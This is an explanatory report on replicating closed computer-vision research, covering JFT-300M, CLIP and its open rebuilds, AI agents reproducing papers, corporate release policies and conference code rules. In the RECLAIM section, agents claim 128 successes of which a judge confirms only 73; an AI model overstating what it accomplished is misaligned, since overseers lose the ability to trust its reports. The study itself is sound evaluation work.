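2. Assemble substitute data. The group collects, say, one million public bird photographs and removes any that are also in the test set.
3. Train at a smaller scale. Small networks come first, because a wrong guess about a setting then costs hours instead of weeks.
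4. Compare on public tests. This works only if the company reported a score on a test that anyone can download.
5. Explain the remaining gap.

The last step takes the most judgement. Say the rebuilt model gets 84%. The group can train it again on half of its photographs and on a quarter of them. If it then gets 82% and 80%, each doubling of the data adds two points. Ten million photographs are about 3.3 doublings beyond one million, so the extra data could explain the missing six points. If each doubling added only half a point, the extra data would explain less than two points. The group should then suspect a wrong setting, better private photographs or an error in the paper. (This kind of extrapolation is rough, since gains from more data usually shrink as scores rise.)

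### JFT-300M and the Vision Transformer

Google built JFT-300M, a private collection of labelled images. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), it contains 300 million images with 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. About 20% of the labels are wrong. The categories vary greatly in size, with two million images of flowers but fewer than 100 in each of more than 3,000 other categories.

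JFT-300M was useful even with these flaws. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained networks on it, then adapted them to find objects in photographs. On a standard test, these networks scored 2.4 to 3.1 points higher than a network first trained on ImageNet, a public collection whose usual version has 1.3 million labelled images. The training took two months on 50 GPUs. Outsiders could have rented the GPUs but couldn't repeat the training because they had no access to the images.

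JFT-300M mattered more in 2020, when *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues) presented Google's Vision Transformer. Most vision systems at the time were convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. That design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. The Vision Transformer instead cuts a picture into squares, often 16 pixels wide, and processes them much as a language model processes words. It has to learn from examples much of what a convolutional network gets from its design.

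The largest Vision Transformer trained on JFT-300M reached 88.55% on ImageNet, slightly above the best earlier result. A smaller version reached 87.8% with JFT-300M and 85.3% with ImageNet-21k, a public collection of 14 million images. It reached only 76.5% when trained on the 1.3 million ImageNet images alone and at a lower image resolution. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that transformers "do not generalize well when trained on insufficient amounts of data".

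Training on JFT-300M used about three times as much compute as training on ImageNet-21k, which may explain part of the 2.5-point gap between the results. Google released some trained models and the code for adapting them to new tasks, but not the JFT-300M images, so outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison.

### DeiT and Google's own follow-up

Two months later, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, showed that the design needed far less data than Google's paper suggested. The team, from Facebook and Sorbonne University, trained one of Google's smaller Vision Transformer designs, with 86 million weights, on the 1.3 million ImageNet images alone. Their version, called DeiT, reached 83.1% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for Google's version with the same design and images. Repeated runs varied by only about 0.1 points,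 so chance can't explain the 5.2-point gain.

DeiT also needed little compute to train. The main run took 53 hours on one machine with eight GPUs, and adapting the model to larger images took another 20.

The gain came from a better training method. Touvron and colleagues altered the training pictures much more heavily, for instance with two techniques that blend two pictures into one, which helps a network learn more from a small collection. Without those two techniques, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 76.7%. They also changed Google's setting for weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, because the published value worsened training in their setup.

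Public code also helped Touvron and colleagues, who started from a free software library. Ross Wightman, an independent researcher, had already written a version of the Vision Transformer for that library and raised the model's score from 77.9% to 79.35%.

The DeiT researchers then used distillation, training their model to imitate a convolutional network as well as to match the correct labels. The convolutional network had been trained only on the same ImageNet images, so this added no outside data. With much longer training, DeiT reached 85.2% accuracy, compared with 84.15% for Google's model of about the same size trained on JFT-300M. The comparison slightly favors DeiT, because Google hadn't used the new recipe when training on JFT-300M.

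Google researchers and Wightman later reached a similar conclusion in *How to train your ViT?* (Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021). They trained Vision Transformers on the public ImageNet-21k images, and their best models matched or beat earlier ones trained on the private JFT-300M images. Well-chosen image alterations and related techniques improved the models about as much as using ten times more data, but matching a model trained on more data took roughly the same amount of compute. A university group without the private images could now catch up if it could pay for the longer training.

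These rebuilds confirmed that the Vision Transformer works and showed that it does not need hundreds of millions of images. They did not test Google's top score of 88.55%, which came from a model with 632 million weights, about twice as many as the largest model in either follow-up. Dosovitskiy and colleagues said they had removed copies of the test pictures from JFT-300M, but outsiders still cannot check this.

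Facebook, another large company, made the first rebuild with a university. The work needed only one machine, so a university group could have afforded it, but Facebook had the staff to run dozens of variations within weeks.

### CLIP and its public copies

In 2021 OpenAI released the code and weights of CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, but kept its training data private. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe the training in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They used 400 million pictures from the internet, each with accompanying text, and trained CLIP to match pictures to their texts in batches of 32,768 pairs.

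A user can then give CLIP a photograph and a list of captions such as "a photo of a heron" and "a photo of a gull", and it picks the caption that fits best. It can therefore sort pictures into categories without labelled examples of each category, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

CLIP's public weights made it easy to check its main results. *DataComp* (Gadre et al., 2023) ran two of the released models on ImageNet and got 63.4% and 75.5%, the same as OpenAI had reported. But nobody outside OpenAI could retrain CLIP on its original data or find out what the 400 million image-text pairs contained.

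LAION, a German non-profit, set out to replace the unreleased pairs of images and captions used to train CLIP. For *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann and colleagues, 2021), the team collected pictures and captions from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and used CLIP itself to discard pairs that didn't match. This was practical, but the substitute data could reproduce CLIP's weaknesses. A second collection, LAION-5B, had more than five billion pairs, 2.3 billion of them in English.

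Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used these collections to train a series of models with OpenCLIP, a public version of the training code, and published the work at CVPR 2023 as *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*. The team came from LAION, the German supercomputing centre in Jülich, two American universities and Hugging Face. Its training runs used up to 1,520 GPUs, more than a quarter of the number in Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer.

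The table shows zero-shot ImageNet accuracy for three model sizes. The MetaCLIP figures and most of the others come from *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023).

| Training data | Pairs | Small (ViT-B/32) | Medium (ViT-B/16) | Large (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private data | 400 million | 63.4% | 68.3% | 75.5% |
| LAION-400M | 400 million | 60.0% | – | 72.8% |
| LAION-2B (English part of LAION-5B) | 2.3 billion | – | – | 75.2% |
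| MetaCLIP | 400 million | 65.5% | 70.8% | 76.2% |

Trained on the same number of image-text pairs, LAION's large model scored 2.7 points below OpenAI's. Using nearly six times as many pairs closed most of the gap. The results confirmed that OpenAI's method worked, but also suggested that OpenAI had chosen its data better, at least for this test.

Training on public data worked better on a different test, in which Cherti and colleagues used the large models to find the picture that belonged to a caption. The right picture was among OpenCLIP's top five results 71.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for CLIP.

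The same pattern appeared as the models grew. Cherti and colleagues fitted the formula *E* = *βC*^*α*, where *E* is the error rate, *C* is the training compute, and *α* and *β* are constants. On ImageNet, *α* was −0.16 for CLIP and −0.11 for OpenCLIP, so ten times the compute cut CLIP's errors by 31% and OpenCLIP's by 22%. On one of the two retrieval tests, ten times the compute cut CLIP's errors in finding pictures by 11% and OpenCLIP's by 17%.

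Cherti and colleagues think the training data caused these differences. The networks had the same design. The main difference in training was the number of pairs processed at a time, and changing it shifted accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. Their explanation is plausible, but the trend for CLIP is based on only three models.

Because LAION's data were public, the team could also search them for test images, and found few or none. Outsiders can't run this check on CLIP because its training data aren't public.

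### MetaCLIP's reconstruction of the data

Xu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried to work out how OpenAI had chosen its image-text pairs. Radford and colleagues had described the method in a few sentences. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 terms, mostly from Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each term.

The team rebuilt the list of terms but had to guess some details. OpenAI had included the titles of Wikipedia articles above "a certain search volume" without giving the number. The team couldn't find the search figures, so it used page views from 26 randomly chosen days. It also didn't know which websites OpenAI had used, and took its pairs from Common Crawl.

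The limit of 20,000 pairs was very important because it kept common words from crowding out rarer ones, such as the names of particular birds. Without it, about 3% of the terms accounted for 94.5% of all matches, and "photo" alone had 54 million.

Xu and colleagues tested each part of the selection on the small model. Training on unselected English pairs gave 57.4% accuracy on ImageNet. Keeping only pairs that matched a search term raised this to 60.8%, and adding the limit raised it to 65.5%, compared with 63.4% for OpenAI's model. LAION's selection used neither the search terms nor the limit, which may explain why its models scored lower.

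MetaCLIP therefore shows that the published outline, with sensible guesses, is enough to make data at least as good as OpenAI's for this purpose. The higher score suggests that the two datasets differ, although small differences in training could also have contributed. Meta published the selection code and the number of pairs for each term but not the chosen pairs, so other groups have to rerun the selection on their own copy of the web.

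### The cost and risk of open data

LAION and DataComp release links to pictures instead of the pictures themselves. This keeps the files small and avoids republishing other people's images, but links stop working, so two groups that download the same list a year apart will end up with different training data. *DanQing* (2026) describes a public collection of Chinese pictures and captions that began with 1.05 billion links. Filtering and failed downloads reduced these to 475 million pictures, and further filtering left nearly 100 million pairs, which take up about 12 terabytes.

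Publishing links to billions of unchecked pictures is also dangerous. LAION-400M came with automatic tags, based on CLIP, that marked less than 1% of the collection as sexual or otherwise unsafe. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. Anyone who had downloaded the full collection had probably downloaded some of these images.

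LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with help from child protection organisations. That is roughly one link in 2.5 million, so the removal should barely affect a model's accuracy. But for eight months nobody could obtain the data behind OpenCLIP from its source, and models already trained on the old collection remained in use.

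The Stanford researchers could find the images because the data were public. Private collections gathered from the web may contain similar material, and only the companies that hold them can check. This supports letting outside experts inspect large collections, but not publishing them unchecked. LAION could have matched its links against child protection organisations' lists before the first release.

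### Molmo and newer open models

More recent systems answer questions about pictures in full sentences. Many groups that wanted to build an open one trained it on answers from a company's closed model, so the result still depended on that company. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, avoided this dependence. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024; published at CVPR 2025) presents the Molmo family of models, which have public weights, and PixMo, the new data used to train them.

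According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the PixMo dataset contains detailed picture captions, questions and answers, and examples of pointing at things in a picture, all collected without a closed vision model. The largest Molmo model matched closed models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, across 11 standard tests and 325,231 human comparisons.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* also describes Molmo as "built entirely from scratch", which isn't quite right. The largest version started from Alibaba's language model Qwen2-72B and used OpenAI's CLIP to process images. Neither company has released the training data for these parts. Outsiders can therefore repeat the training done by the Allen Institute, but not the whole process from raw data.

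At least the CLIP part could be replaced with MetaCLIP. Another candidate is OpenVision, a family of models that researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, released in 2025 with public code, weights and training data. They reported that it matched or beat CLIP when used to process images within a larger system.

### How well AI agents replicate papers

AI agents can now do much of the programming that a rebuild requires. These programs use a language model to plan a task, write and run code, and react to the results. The agents in the ReproBridge study did well, but they had the authors' code and worked on measurements that people had already reproduced. Rebuilding a result from a paper's text is harder.

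Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested this on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they chose in advance the cheapest experiment that supported its main claim, and decided how close the agent's result had to be. Four agents then tried each paper once:

- When the authors had released code, data and weights, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results.
- When only the weights were missing, the best agent reproduced 27%.
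- When there was no code but the data were public, the best agent replicated 15%.

The tests left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so the best agents available in 2026 would probably do better. The three groups also contained different papers, so the missing code may not explain the whole drop. A better test would give the same agents the same papers, both with their code and with it hidden.

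The agents seldom ran out of compute, and failed attempts used 29% of their GPU budget on average. In 38 of the 132 attempts without code, the agent wrote its own version of the method but never checked any of it against the paper's numbers. In another 24, it ran the wrong experiment. A careful doctoral student would avoid many of these mistakes, and better agents may too.

The agents claimed 128 successes, but an AI judge that examined their logs and outputs confirmed only 73 across all 400 attempts. Three people also graded the attempts and mostly agreed with the judge. Each attempt cost about $12, which works out to $66 per confirmed success.

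In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face and the website AlphaXiv ran a much larger public effort, inviting people to check ICML 2026 papers with coding agents. Hugging Face offered the first 750 participants $20 each in GPU credit (*Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people submitted reports on 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge accepted at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 (12%). In 23%, at least one claim was contested or appeared false.

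Many of the tests were smaller than the original experiments, and different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so the 23% figure doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of ICML papers are wrong.

Training agents specifically for replication seems to help. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed figures from 100 well-known papers and had agents recreate them in an hour, with one seventh of a GPU. Their agent, Faraday, is a fairly small model that directs OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to write the code. On papers about AI for science, a field it hadn't trained on, Faraday scored 6% higher on average than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5 working alone.

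These scores measure the quality of an attempt, not the share of papers that replicated. An AI judge awarded them, partly for good experimental practice. Faraday had trained on scores from the same kind of judge, which probably gave it an advantage. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work, but the cases they compared were ones where the judge had already favoured it.

### What agents change for closed results

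Outsiders can already learn something useful when an agent replicates a result, but they still learn little when it fails. Suppose they think a paper's claim is 80% likely to be true, and that an agent would replicate it 15% of the time if it is true and 1% of the time if it is false. A success would raise the probability to 98%, while a failure would lower it only to 77%. If agents could replicate 90% of true claims, a failure would lower the probability to 29%, and authors who had withheld their code would need to explain the failure.

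Agents help most when a company withholds the code for a fairly small experiment on public data. Salunkhe and colleagues left out papers whose data outsiders couldn't get, and limited each experiment to the equivalent of 96 hours on one high-end GPU. Even within that limit, the agents succeeded in only one of 48 attempts at the experiments that needed the most computing. For a model like CLIP, the main obstacles are still the data and the GPUs, which an agent can't supply.

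## Why company laboratories release some work and withhold the rest

OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not its training data, and Google released code for the Vision Transformer but not the JFT-300M images. The paper, code, weights and data carry different risks, so a company usually decides about each one separately.

### Who approves a release

Companies rarely publish their approval rules in full, and their practices vary. The table shows the questions each kind of release tends to raise and who is likely to influence the decision.

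| Release | Main questions | Who is likely to have a say |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Does it give competitors a useful method? Does it make a product look bad? | Research managers, sometimes product and legal staff |
| Code | Does the company own all of it? Does it contain passwords or need private programs to run? | Managers, engineers, lawyers |
| Weights | Could a rival sell the model? Could someone misuse it? | Product and safety staff, sometimes senior executives |
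| Data | Whose pictures are they, and what did the owners agree to? | Lawyers, privacy staff, outside owners of the data |

A company may approve a paper months before it decides whether to release the code, so authors who write "code coming soon" may not yet know whether they will get permission.

At Meta, a new independent committee of directors approves the safety criteria for releasing models and audits whether releases meet them, according to the newsletter Sources. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, calls this a meaningful concession from a founder-controlled company, but thought in August that the real test would come with a truly advanced model. The committee presumably doesn't review the code for an ordinary vision paper.

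### Competition

A new method is worth more to a company while its rivals don't know about it. This seems to be the main reason for Google DeepMind's stricter publishing rules, which the *Financial Times* reported in 2025 after speaking to seven current and former researchers. According to an account of the report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or video, for six months. Researchers also often have to convince several members of staff that a paper is worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind today publishing Google's 2017 work on the transformer, the design that led to both modern language models and the Vision Transformer.

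The researchers in that report were anonymous, but Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of AI systems, made a similar complaint under his own name. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he left DeepMind, after seven years at Google, because it had become considerably harder to get papers approved. He had kept publishing only by pushing papers through "regardless of what the rules say", so a count of his papers would not have revealed the problem.

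DeepMind responded, according to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, that telling researchers early what they can publish saves them wasted effort, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both claims may be true, but the total doesn't show which papers went unpublished. In August 2026 a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy, but that doesn't necessarily include autonomy over what it publishes.

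Competition is a good reason to delay a paper about a method that is going into a product. It is a weaker reason to withhold code once the paper is out, because rivals already have the idea and the code mostly saves them time. Evaluation code gives them almost no help. If the paper leaves out a setting that matters, releasing the method's code reveals more, but the omission also makes the paper harder to check.

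Protecting a method also doesn't explain why a company would suppress unflattering results. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocks some papers entirely, including comparisons that make its Gemini models look bad. If Gemini and a rival are equally good, Gemini will come out ahead in about ten of twenty comparisons. If only those ten are published, readers see Gemini win every time, and releasing the code for all ten would not correct the impression. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so the motive can't always have been to make Google look better.

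It is unclear how much of this affects computer vision. The embargo would cover image and video generators. A paper ready for CVPR's November deadline but held until May would also miss ECCV's spring deadline. DeepMind published D4RT, the 2026 award winner, without its code.

### Copyright and privacy in the training data

Companies have the strongest case for withholding images when those images belong to other people. Google couldn't publish the American mammograms because a hospital system owned them. Meta trained DINOv3 on about 1.7 billion pictures from public Instagram posts, but the people who posted them did not agree to let Meta give copies to other research groups. LAION's withdrawal of its collections shows that even publishing links to images can cause serious problems.

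The same argument is much weaker for code. Weights are in between, since a network can memorise parts of its training data and an attacker can sometimes extract them. This might do harm if the data includes medical scans, but it does little if the data is photographs of herons.

A company can also disclose a lot about its data without releasing it. It can publish the program that selected the images, as Meta did for MetaCLIP, or let outsiders submit test images and tell them how many were in the training set. The second option would answer one of the main questions about JFT-300M, which is how many test images it contains.

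Lawyers may still object to a detailed description, because it would help photographers discover that the company had used their work without permission. That risk to the company is real, but it gives other researchers little reason to trust the result. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in August 2026 that restrictions on training data put American open models at a disadvantage, according to Patience. Looser rules on training might make companies more willing to name their sources, but would not by themselves let them distribute the pictures.

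### Misuse

A company that sells access to a model can block a user or switch the model off, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Critics of open release mention dangers including misinformation, cyberattacks and biological threats (Fortune, 2025). Meta gave a version of its Muse Spark model extra safety training before releasing it in October 2026, because users would be running it without the guardrails of Meta's own services. Users can often undo such training by training the model a little more.

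Meta has also argued that openness makes models safer. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), it said that outside developers and researchers could "stress test" its models and find problems quickly. Both arguments can be right, depending on the model. Outsiders are good at finding flaws, but this helps less if nobody can fix the copies already in use.

The misuse argument is weak for most vision work, such as the bird model or a network that estimates how far away a wall is. It is serious for a program that recognises faces in a crowd or makes fake videos of real people. Companies worried about misuse can also give weights to vetted researchers first. OpenAI did something similar with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, releasing progressively larger versions over nine months, ending with the full model.

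### Internal systems and staff time

Code that depends on a company's internal systems, as Google's did in the mammography dispute, takes time to prepare for release. Suppose one person needs three weeks to remove the internal parts from a paper's code, write instructions and test them on an ordinary machine. The 39 papers that Google announced at ICCV 2025 would then take 117 weeks, or about two and a half people working for a year. Google can afford this, but the three weeks usually come from a researcher whose manager would prefer another paper or a better product.

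The work of releasing code is probably decreasing. A company could have AI agents repair and package its code before release, as ReproBridge did with code already public. It can also publish code without promising to maintain it or answer questions.

### What companies gain from releasing work

Researchers want to publish, partly because their next job depends on it. Carlini left one laboratory over its approach to publishing, and chose Anthropic partly because its staff seemed to have the same philosophy about publishing security research. But Carlini also says that Anthropic doesn't publish its work on training models or designing products. The need to recruit researchers therefore seems to be a better reason to let them write papers than to release all the code, weights and data behind those papers.

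Releasing a model can also lead other people to build on it. Meta reports that scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory are using two of its families of vision models, Segment Anything and DINO. Meta's *Reimagining Independence* reports that a robotics group at the University of Pittsburgh is using them too. A Meta press release from November 2026 describes researchers adapting its open-weight models to find where epilepsy starts in the brain. Meta picked these success stories for publicity, but INSID3, the CVPR 2026 paper built on DINOv3, shows that vision researchers do use the models.

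A company can profit from wide use of the models it releases if that use increases sales of its other products. NVIDIA, for example, sells the chips that run AI models, so it gains when more people run them. NVIDIA says that Uber and Zoom use its open models, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026).

A free model can also hurt competitors who charge for theirs. Zuckerberg has said that releasing Llama, Meta's earlier family of language models, "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for companies that sell access. Patience likewise argues that Meta gives up very little income by releasing Muse Glimmer, a small model that came out in August 2026, while the free model pushes down prices for simple tasks. Meta does lose the record of what users ask and where the model fails, which it could have used for training.

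The competition argument therefore depends heavily on how a company makes its money. Similar weights could be a product at OpenAI and advertising at Meta, so two companies may make opposite decisions about release even if they care equally about science.

### How policies have changed

Meta has a long record of releasing vision models. In 2023 it published the code and weights of Segment Anything, a model that outlines whatever object a user clicks on, and released 11 million images for research. It also released its Llama language models that year.

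Meta's policy on language models then changed twice within months. In April 2026, its reorganised AI laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. An updated version, also closed, followed on August 5. Five days later, Meta released Muse Glimmer and promised to open the updated Muse Spark too.

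Zuckerberg explained Meta's return to open models in a long essay, arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with Chinese ones (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*). Patience thinks such a quick reversal looks more like a response to events than a plan.

Meta kept its promise in October by releasing the open-weight model Muse Spark Open. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company wants to keep a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Meta seems to have treated its vision models differently, since it was still promoting Segment Anything and DINO as open in July, when its best language model was closed.

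OpenAI published CLIP's weights in 2021, but its 2023 report on the language model GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety. That year Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said the company had been wrong to share so much and that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise". OpenAI released the weights of two language models in August 2025, but Nolan wrote a year later that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed.

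Chinese companies now release some of the strongest open models. According to Patience, models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu took a large share of downloads on Hugging Face while Llama stalled. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 85 on a coding test, compared with 76.4 for Meta's Muse Spark Open. Muse Spark Open did better than the Chinese models on a test of using software tools. Chinese companies probably release their models partly because foreign customers who wouldn't send them data can run an open model on their own computers.

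### What licences allow

A company that puts files online still has to license them to give others permission to use them. Licences for models fall roughly into three types.

| Type | Example | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of proteins and other molecules | Non-commercial use; academics must apply for the weights |
| Commercial with conditions | Muse Spark Open | Free for many developers, but with limits on some businesses and uses |
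| Permissive | Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 licence | Almost any use, including commercial, if users keep the legal notices |

Riley reports that a company selling Muse Spark Open as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million in a year, that products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and that military and critical infrastructure uses are prohibited. The older Llama licences also had conditions, including a limit on monthly users, so Patience considers Muse Glimmer's licence the most permissive Meta has given a model of this kind.

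A university group that only wants to check a paper can usually do so under any of the three licences. A research-only licence causes more trouble for company researchers, who may not know whether an experiment counts as commercial, and for anyone who hopes to turn a method into a product. When the dispute is about checking results, what a company releases usually matters more than the licence.

### Why public weights are not enough

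Companies often call a model "open source" when they have released only its weights. Patience objects to this label for Muse Glimmer because Meta did not publish the training data, the proportions in which it was mixed or the training recipe.

Even with the data and recipe, outsiders might not have been able to repeat the training, because Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from a larger teacher model, Muse Spark, which was closed at the time. The version of Muse Spark that Meta opened in October had been through extra safety training, so it may not give the same answers as the original teacher.

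Running a large model can also be difficult. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would need 1.6 terabytes, so those computers can hold only a version compressed to about one byte per parameter or less. Compression can change a model's scores slightly, so an outsider whose score is half a point below Meta's would have to find out whether compression was responsible.

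### Whether strict rules would drive companies away

Company researchers sometimes argue that if conferences required code and weights, their employers would publish less, and the field would lose papers as well as code.

Suppose companies contribute to 100 papers at a conference and release code for 40 of them. The conference then makes code compulsory. The companies agree to release code for another 35 papers and keep the other 25 out of the conference, which leaves 75 company papers, all with code. Whether this is an improvement depends on how useful the 25 were without code, and on whether they disappear or are posted as preprints. They would probably include many of the papers that rely most on private data and large computing clusters, which are the hardest for outsiders to replicate.

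A conference rule requiring code could also help company researchers persuade their managers to release it. At present, a manager who refuses loses little, because the paper can appear anyway. Under the rule, the researchers could tell the manager that the paper would not be published without the code. But the rule could hurt a doctoral student on an internship, who might lose their main paper of the year because the company's lawyers blocked the release.

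There is little direct evidence about which effect would be larger. DeepMind reportedly tightened its publication rules without any conference forcing it to release code. So companies do hold papers back when the disadvantages of publishing seem too great, and lenient conference rules don't guarantee that they will keep publishing.

One example from outside computer vision is DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. *Nature* made an exception to its usual policy and published the paper without the code in May 2024. Many scientists protested, and DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use that November. The pressure worked, but only after *Nature* had accepted the paper, so nobody knows whether DeepMind would have withdrawn it if the journal had insisted on the code. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who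 runs the AI company Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would release projects as important as AlphaFold so readily under its new rules.

Companies' share of papers at general AI conferences stopped rising around 2020, at about the time that some conferences introduced reproducibility checklists. The timing is only weak evidence that the checklists caused the change, because authors could still keep their code private and the number of company preprints went on growing.

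To test whether requiring code keeps companies away, researchers would need to compare a conference that made code compulsory with a similar one that didn't, counting the company papers submitted to each before and after the change. Counting only rejected papers would miss the companies that never submitted. Researchers would also need to check whether the missing work was published elsewhere.

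## What conferences require authors to release

None of the six leading conferences in computer vision and machine learning requires authors to publish code as a general condition of acceptance, and none has a general rule that they must publish weights. The rules on data are stricter, but mainly for papers that present a new dataset as a contribution. Several of the deadlines below refer to the camera-ready version, the final version of an accepted paper that authors submit for the proceedings.

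| 2026 rules | Code | Datasets claimed as a contribution | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | Encouraged | Public by the camera-ready deadline | None |
| ECCV | Encouraged, and expected by the camera-ready deadline if promised | Public by the camera-ready deadline if the paper is mainly about the dataset, otherwise strongly encouraged | Removal from the proceedings, but only for papers submitted as dataset papers |
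| NeurIPS, main track | Encouraged, but the paper must offer some way to reproduce or verify its results | Encouraged, with questions in a checklist | Rejection without review if the checklist is missing |
| NeurIPS, evaluations and datasets track | Required if the main contribution is something others will run | Open to reviewers at submission, public by the camera-ready deadline | Rejection without review, or possible removal from the proceedings |

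### CVPR

Authors can attach their code when they submit a paper to CVPR. Reviewers may run it but don't have to, and they must keep it confidential and delete it afterwards. CVPR also expects authors to submit their code if their paper is accepted, but does not require it. The 2022 *Reviewer Guidelines* had the same wording, though the conference and companies' models have since grown much larger.

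In its 2025 advice to authors, CVPR told those with proprietary code that they could simply say so in the submission form. Detailed pseudocode, an outline of a program that a computer cannot run, counted as a code submission. Authors with private data could attach a small made-up dataset to show how their code worked. CVPR expected good papers with credible results to be accepted without code, and treated submitted code as extra evidence for reviewers who found something in the paper unclear.

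CVPR also expected authors to publish any code they had submitted if the paper was accepted. This may have discouraged some companies from submitting code, because a manager might let three reviewers read it in confidence but refuse to publish it.

Reviewers mostly have to take promises of code on trust. Authors can't cite their own public code in a submission because they must stay anonymous, though CVPR lets them write that they will release code. They also can't link to their code when they reply to the reviews. CVPR's guidelines state no penalty for authors who promise code and never publish it.

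The rule on data is firmer. Authors who claim a new dataset as a contribution should have it ready by the camera-ready deadline. If they can't, they may still use the data, but reviewers must judge the paper on its other merits. The researchers with ten million private bird photographs could therefore train on them and report their 90%, as long as they didn't present the collection as a contribution. The guidelines again list no penalty for missing the deadline.

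CVPR 2027 closed for submissions on 16 November 2026 without a new requirement for code or weights. Its call for papers doesn't mention releasing them, and its listed changes for authors cover other matters, such as limits on the number of papers and the use of language models. Every paper must now include a short statement on how the authors used language models, even if they used none, and CVPR rejects papers without one before review. The organisers could require a similar statement listing which of the code, weights and data the authors will release, and enforce it the same way. This would not force a company to publish anything, but it would give reviewers a specific promise to consider.

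### ECCV's rule on datasets

ECCV introduced a stricter policy in 2026. Authors choose one of five types for their paper, including algorithms, theory, and datasets and benchmarks. According to ECCV's *Guidance to Authors on Contribution Types*, authors who choose the dataset type must do the following:

1. In the submission, they name any parts of the dataset that they won't release. Reviewers don't count those parts as contributions, and assume that the rest will be public.
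2. By the camera-ready deadline, they put the dataset online at a stable address and print that address in the paper.
3. They make sure that the files match what they promised, because the program committee may check.

If there is no working address by the deadline, ECCV removes the paper from the proceedings. Authors may ask users to fill in an access form, provided they don't refuse everyone.

If authors can't release a dataset for legal, privacy or ethical reasons, ECCV does not count it as a contribution, because other researchers can't use it. Authors can still submit a paper based on such data if it makes another substantial contribution, such as a new method or a reusable way of testing models.

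The threat of removal doesn't cover every paper that introduces a dataset. Suppose a paper presents a new bird classifier and, as a second contribution, a new collection of photographs. Its authors can submit it as an algorithms paper, in which case ECCV only "strongly encourages" them to release the photographs on time. Reviewers can object that the paper is really about the dataset, and if the committee agrees, the stricter policy may apply. That should catch blatant cases, but not papers whose main contribution is the method. The rule would usually not cover the training data behind models such as CLIP, because the papers introducing them present a model rather than a dataset.

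### NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

NeurIPS relies more on requiring authors to explain their choices. Every main-track paper must include a checklist, and NeurIPS rejects papers without one before review. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable, and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with the paper.

NeurIPS asks authors whether they provide open access to their code and data. They may answer no, and reviewers can't reject a paper just for lacking code unless the code is central to it, as with a new open-source benchmark. NeurIPS also asks whether the paper contains all the information needed to reproduce its main results, and warns that a "no" here "will not be perceived well by the reviewers".

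The guidance on that second question is the closest any of these conferences comes to a general rule on closed results. Authors who present a new model should give other researchers a way to use it or rebuild it. They may restrict access to a closed model, for instance to registered users, but there should be "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". The paper in the 2026 headline had no code, no public API and private datasets, so it could have met this standard only through its written description.

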